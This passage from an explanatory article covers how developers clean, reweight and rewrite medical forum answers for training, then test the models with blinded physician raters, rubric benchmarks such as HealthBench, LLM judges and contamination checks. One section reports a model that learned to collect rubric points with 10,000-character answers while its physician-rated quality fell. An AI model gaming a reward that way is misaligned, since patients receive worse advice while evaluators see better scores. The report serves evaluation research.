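Giving less weight to a topic with many poor answers can improve the dataset's statistics without improving the model's answers on that topic. Suppose 20% of the answers about side effects omit an important warning, compared with 5% of the rest. If weighting reduces the share of side-effect answers from 30% to 10%, the overall omission rate falls from 9.5% (0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5%) to 6.5% (0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5%). That is a drop of almost a third, but a user who asks about side effects is as likely as before to get an answer without the warning.

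Computing the weights takes minutes, but finding out what people ask requires records of real use, which raise privacy problems and don't exist before a product's release. Rare topics cause the most trouble. If a topic makes up 0.1% of 50,000 forum answers but 5% of real use, its 50 answers each get a weight of 50, so one bad answer counts as 50. It is safer to cap the weights, perhaps at five, and commission new answers for topics that need more. Topics missing from the forum also need new answers, because there is nothing to weight.

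The arithmetic is certain, but the benefit for a model trained on forum advice is not. That part rests on reasoning alone.

### One answer through every step

In the earlier invented example, a woman with a burning stomach asked whether she could take omeprazole with ibuprofen. The physician said yes, but told her to stop the ibuprofen, use acetaminophen instead, and go to the ER if her stools turned black.

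A model rewrites the reply. It adds a sentence of sympathy, explains that omeprazole reduces stomach acid, and suggests that a warning about vomiting blood may be missing. A physician approves the warning and adds that the patient should stay within the dose on the acetaminophen package. The physician also deletes the model's sentence "You probably have an ulcer", because the original physician had not said so, and moves the advice to stop the ibuprofen to the beginning.

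The post does not mention blood thinners, earlier ulcers or the colour of the woman's stools, so the reviewer writes an opening turn that asks about them. She then writes two continuations. In one, the woman has none of these risks and gets the revised advice. In the other, her stools are already black and the model tells her to go to the ER now. The woman never answered these questions on the forum, so the developer records that both continuations are constructed.

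The label reads "verified physician, public forum, 2021, text only; revised with a second physician, 2026". The conversations get an ordinary prompt because a professional has checked them. Unreviewed replies that diagnose at once get the inoculation prompt. The forum has no good answer for someone with kidney disease, for whom ibuprofen carries other risks, so the developer also commissions one.

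Finally, the developer applies the weight of one third for side effects. The post now appears in two conversations, so each gets a weight of one sixth. Otherwise, using the post twice would have doubled its influence. If the reviewer had missed a wrong dose, none of the later steps would have corrected it.

| Bias | Correction | What tends to go wrong | Tested on online advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
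| Curt tone or missing warnings | Rewriting with professional review | New claims enter, or the main point gets buried | Yes, on HealthCareMagic replies |
| Advice given without asking questions | Follow-up questions from threads, or rebuilt dialogues | The model invents facts or delays urgent advice | Yes, on r/AskDocs threads with simulated patients |
| Forum conditions treated as normal | Provenance labels | The model does worse on short prompts without a label | Apparently not |
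| A known fault in many answers | Inoculation prompting | The fault returns when a prompt resembles the training | On r/ChangeMyView, but apparently not on professionals' answers |
| Answers that relied on a lost photo or record | New answers written from the text alone | High cost and too few writers | No, reasoning alone |
| One site's habits throughout the data | Mixing sources | The larger or wordier source takes over | Partly, in HuatuoGPT |
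| Too many questions on some topics | Reweighting | A few answers on rare topics count too heavily | No, reasoning alone |

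## Testing the trained model

A developer can't tell from a dataset alone whether cleaning and rewriting the forum answers has improved the model's advice. The most direct test is to train the same base model on several versions of the data and have professionals score the resulting models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

### A controlled comparison

The comparison needs four training sets of equal size. One is a random sample of raw forum answers. The other three use the same questions, those left after cleaning, but one pairs them with the original forum answers, one with rewritten answers and one with practice-based answers.

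Professionals would have to write the practice-based answers. They could interview an actor who plays the poster and knows the rest of the case, then give their advice. The training examples must include the interview, because otherwise the model would learn to rely on facts it had not seen. The same problem arises when a post's photos are lost. These answers cost the most, so the number a developer can afford determines the size of all four sets.

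The developer should also test the base model before any fine-tuning, to find out whether any of the training sets made it worse.

Chance affects training too, so one run may turn out better than another on the same data. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of training with rubrics, ran each method in its main comparison three times with different random seeds. A developer can do the same and draw test answers from every run.

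The test questions should come from threads not used in training, and some should come from outside the forum. Suppose raters accept 40% of the answers from the model trained on raw data, 55% from the one trained on rewritten answers, and 60% from the one trained on practice-based answers. Cleaning and rewriting would then have closed three quarters of the gap between the raw and practice-based models, (55 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40). If the practice-based model did no better than the raw one, the forum setting would matter less for training than its critics expect.

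### Raters and sample size

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) offers a good model for the rating form. Physicians read four chatbots' answers to each question in random order, without seeing the chatbots' names. An answer was acceptable if a board-certified specialist might have written it to the patient. Otherwise, the physician marked it as problematic and gave the reasons, such as unsafe advice or a missing fact or question. A long answer with critical information at the end could count as poorly written.

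The physicians rated 21.6% to 43.2% of answers as problematic, depending on the chatbot, though the chatbots date from late 2024. Only one physician rated the answers to each question, so there is no way to tell how often a second would have agreed. It would be safer to have two physicians rate each answer.

To compare two models, a developer needs roughly this many answers from each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

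Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' true rates of acceptable answers. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power). For rates of 45% and 55%, n is about 390 answers per model. Detecting a 5-point difference near one half takes about 1,560 per model, but distinguishing rates of 5% and 15% takes only about 140.

The formula assumes independent answers, so the 390 answers must come from 390 different questions. If both models answer the same questions, the developer can compare them question by question and may need fewer. For a 10-point difference, about 235 questions are enough if the two models' verdicts disagree on 30% of them. Testing all six pairs of the four trained models raises the chance of finding a difference where none exists, and a standard correction increases the 390 to about 600. The developer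 can avoid this increase by choosing one main comparison in advance.

In *CounselBench*, Li and colleagues found that raters took a median of 82 minutes to rate 20 answers. At that speed, rating 390 answers from each of five models, including the base model, would take about 270 hours if every answer were rated twice.

### What to measure

An overall verdict does not show which habits have changed, so the raters should also score these six:

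| Measure | Test questions | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for missing facts | A full case, and the same case without a deciding fact | Requests for that fact in each version |
| Urgency fits the case | Emergencies, minor complaints and cases in between | Advice to seek care too late, and too early |
| Refers when needed, not by reflex | Questions that need a professional, and questions that don't | Referrals in each group |
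| Makes no false claim of credentials | Ordinary questions, and "Are you a doctor?" | Claims to have a licence, patients or a practice |
| Names the jurisdiction | One question set in two places, and with no place given | Wrong local rules, and failures to ask or say which place's rules apply |
| Behaves well outside advice | General questions, worded plainly and as forum posts | Harmful, deceptive or illegal suggestions |

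The first three measures need both questions where a habit is appropriate and questions where it isn't, because a model could otherwise score well by overdoing the habit. For example, a model that sends everyone to a doctor will never miss a necessary referral. A useful result is the difference between the two groups, such as referrals on 95% of the questions that need one and 10% of the rest.

Jurisdiction matters in medicine as well as law. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) applied an English-language medical test to Japan and found that the topics often carried over, but the standards for a safe answer depended heavily on local clinical norms. Raters should therefore know the health system or law of the place the question is about.

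False credentials and misbehaviour outside advice should both be rare. If neither appears in 390 answers, the true rate could still be about 0.8%.

### Scoring with rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring an answer without comparing it to a single reference answer. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries worked with the company on the conversations and about 48,000 criteria. The model GPT-4.1 checks an answer against each criterion.

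Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and an answer's score is the points it earns divided by the total positive points available. For example, a rubric for the woman with the sore calf might give 10 points for recommending a scan today, 7 for warning about chest pain, and 3 for explaining why the flight and the pill matter. It might take off 10 for saying she can wait until next week. An answer that gives the warning and the explanation but never mentions a scan would still score 10 out of 20, or 50%.

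#### How far the physicians agreed

OpenAI also had physicians judge whether answers met criteria that apply to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. At least two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They disagreed most often about whether an answer sought enough context (30.0%) and whether it handled emergency referrals properly (25.8%). These criteria closely match the first three measures in the table, so a developer should expect noisy scores on those measures.

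The physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but on only 13.4% of cases in which the medicine itself was uncertain, about the same rate as when there was no uncertainty. Many forum posts lack context, so raters will probably disagree about them often. Writing fuller test questions would help only a little, because missing or ambiguous information explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

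GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. It scored 0.709 on macro F1, which gives equal weight to spotting met and unmet criteria. The physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme.

#### How physicians' own answers scored

Physicians who wrote answers without AI help scored below the models. In September 2024, physicians could still improve the models' answers by editing them. By April 2025, OpenAI's newer models were outscoring physicians who worked without AI. OpenAI acknowledged that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies.

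HealthBench Professional followed in 2026. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 cases based on clinicians' queries, with a score that adjusts for length. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and a version set up for clinicians scored 59.0. OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it, but about a third of the examples came from doctors' attempts to expose weaknesses in models, which should have made the test harder for the models.

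OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) also compares GPT-5.5 Instant with physicians, and doesn't rely only on rubric scores. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated the model's above those written by other physicians. The panel also found that the model missed warning signs, ignored local health care or failed to ask for context less often than the physicians did. This is much better evidence than a comparison with r/AskDocs, because the physicians who wrote the responses knew the task and had time for it, but it still covers only written responses rather than care itself.

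Even recruited experts write briefly. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, experts' reference answers averaged 94 words, while models' answers are typically 200 to 500 words long.

#### Criticisms of rubrics

Draelos and colleagues object that HealthBench penalises only the unsafe advice its writers foresaw. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested this by having a model insert a single medical error into each of many answers. Clinical reviewers checked a sample, and in 80.3% of reviews they concluded that the error could change diagnosis or treatment. Yet the most common result was no change in the answer's score.

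The original beat the faulty version in only 59.9% of HealthBench pairs, counting ties as half, compared with 50% expected by chance. The result for HealthBench Professional was close to chance, probably in part because it averages about two criteria per question, while HealthBench averages 11. Wrong doses were among the errors that rubrics detected least well, although the reviewers agreed that these mistakes mattered.

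Farrow and colleagues then used a search tool to check the claims in 380 pairs with tied scores. It caught about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged something in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody had verified the originals.

Adding up points can also favor worse answers, especially if a developer trains on the rubric as well as testing with it. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, researchers rewarded a small model for each criterion it met. Its HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model had learned to collect easy points with long answers. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral.

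The researchers reduced the damage by grouping criteria and giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group. PhysicianBench, a test of AI agents that work with health records, is stricter. A case counts as a success only if the agent passes every check. For forum-trained models, a developer could require an answer to get the urgency right before it earns any other points.

Critics also disagree about how well evidence supports the criteria. *GAPS* (2025), which generates rubrics from clinical guidelines, objects that HealthBench's writers chose and weighted criteria without stating a basis. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and treatment outcomes, compared HealthBench Professional's clinical criteria with guidelines and conservatively estimated that the guidelines supported 86% of them. This answers much of the objection for the newer test, but not for the original HealthBench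 or for the weights.

*Beyond the Rubric* (2025) reports a Western bias in HealthBench after using it to evaluate Myna Bolo, a chatbot for sexual and reproductive health. Some criteria were based on legal protections or dollar costs that did not fit the chatbot's users. These users also preferred brief next steps and warning signs to detailed guidelines, so a rubric that rewards completeness could penalise the answers they find most useful.

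### When a model can do the judging

Paying professionals to rate answers for hundreds of hours is expensive, so developers often use LLM judges. Li and colleagues tested nine of them on *CounselBench* answers that mental health professionals had rated. Most judges gave higher scores than the professionals did, particularly for factual consistency. All nine judges gave every source of answers the lowest toxicity score, even though the professionals had objected to some of the language.

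The judges also had to pick out problem sentences. Li and colleagues compared the judges' choices with sentences that at least two professionals had flagged, and most judges found none of the toxic or incorrect ones. This is a more serious problem than their disagreement with the professionals over which model was better. Every judge preferred Gemini to GPT-4 overall, whereas the professionals preferred GPT-4, but by an average of only 0.02 points, so the reversal means little.

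For the study, ten clinicians wrote 120 questions designed to provoke six faults, such as recommending a drug or sounding apathetic. Five other practitioners checked 1,080 answers from nine models for the fault each question targeted. GPT-5 named specific medication in 47% of its answers to the medication questions, while no other model exceeded 10%. But it was judgmental in only 5% of its answers to the questions targeting that fault, compared with 25% for GPT-4.

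Only 20 questions tested each fault, so a measured rate of 50% could mean a true rate from 27% to 73%. A set of this size is good for finding faults, but too small to rank models with fairly close scores.

LLM judges did poorly here too. The best reached an F1 score of 0.50, where 1 would mean finding every fault without a false alarm. The most accurate judge was right 74% of the time, which is about how often a judge that never flagged anything would have been right, since about 26% of the answers had the targeted fault.

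GPT-5 did much better as the judge for MedRedFlag, the set of questions that physicians redirected. Sambara and colleagues had two physicians check 165 of its labels, and the physicians agreed with 93%. The judges of *CounselBench*'s adversarial answers used a similar yes-or-no format, so the format does not explain the difference. But those judges had to recognise faults such as apathy from a general definition and one example.

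The MedRedFlag judge received either the false assumption to look for or the physician's condition for that question. Anyone can check an answer for a sentence that describes splinter removal, and the judge had to quote its evidence. Farrow and colleagues similarly found that, for medical errors, specific criteria worked better than general ones and narrowed the gap between strong and weak judges.

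The 93% figure has its own limits, because only 55 of the labels concerned whether an answer accommodated a false assumption, and physicians on the research team had also written the conditions. A specific condition, like a rubric, can miss an unexpected error. A developer can therefore give an LLM judge questions like "Does the answer ask about earlier blood clots?" and leave the overall safety verdict to professionals.

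### Testing whole conversations

Testing only first replies would miss much of what practice-based training is meant to teach. *MindEval* (2025) points out that HealthBench scores only the final response, even in conversations with several turns. *MindEval* instead has simulated patients talk to the model and scores the whole conversation.

*Can LLMs Move Beyond Short Exchanges to Realistic Therapy Conversations?* tested 18 models on cognitive behavioural therapy and found them much less skilled at dialogue than human counsellors. *PsychEval* (2026) tests models on counselling that runs over six to ten sessions, so they have to remember earlier sessions and adjust their goals.

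*TherapyGym* (2026) explains that such tests rarely use real patients because the patients would have to talk repeatedly to models that may be bad for them, and researchers would have to manage the risks and obtain consent. Its experts rated ten-turn conversations, with five turns for each side, to check whether LLM judges could score therapy skills. A developer who uses a simulated patient needs that check too, because otherwise one model is judging another's conversation with a third and nobody knows whether the scores reflect therapy skill.

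A model fine-tuned on forum answers should also be tested on a conversation in which the simulated patient withholds an important fact unless the model asks for it, then reveals something that changes the advice. In the calf example, the woman could mention chest pain in her third message. The model should then stop asking questions and tell her to call 911. If it repeats its first advice, it may have learned to treat every message as a separate forum post.

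### Questions the model may already have seen

Contamination means that a model's training data included test material. Sambara and colleagues warn that MedRedFlag may have this problem, since its Reddit posts and the physicians' replies are public. A model could then do well by remembering a reply.

Every version in the controlled comparison starts from the same base model, so they all share whatever it has memorised. That makes the comparison fairer than one between models from different companies. Memorisation could still hide a real difference between the versions, because they might all correctly answer the questions whose answers the base model had memorised, whatever their fine-tuning data.

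Developers can check for contamination by rewording the test questions. The models in *Can LLMs Move Beyond Short Exchanges to Realistic Therapy Conversations?* scored well on public questions but worse when experts rephrased them. Memorisation could explain the drop, but the new wording may also have been harder. A developer can test this by having the same experts rephrase questions that have never been public. If scores fall only on the public questions, memorisation is the likelier cause.

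A developer can also give the base model a post and the first half of the physician's reply. If the model continues the reply word for word, the reply was almost certainly in its training data. If it doesn't, the model may still have learned the advice without the exact wording.

The best protection against testing a model on posts it was trained on is to use questions posted after its training data ends. *LiveMedBench* (2026) keeps collecting cases from online medical communities and turns the physicians' replies into a rubric for each case. But the rubrics may omit whatever the physicians left out, and any reply written since ChatGPT's release could be partly AI-generated. It is safer to take only the new questions from the forum and have professionals write the criteria without seeing the replies.
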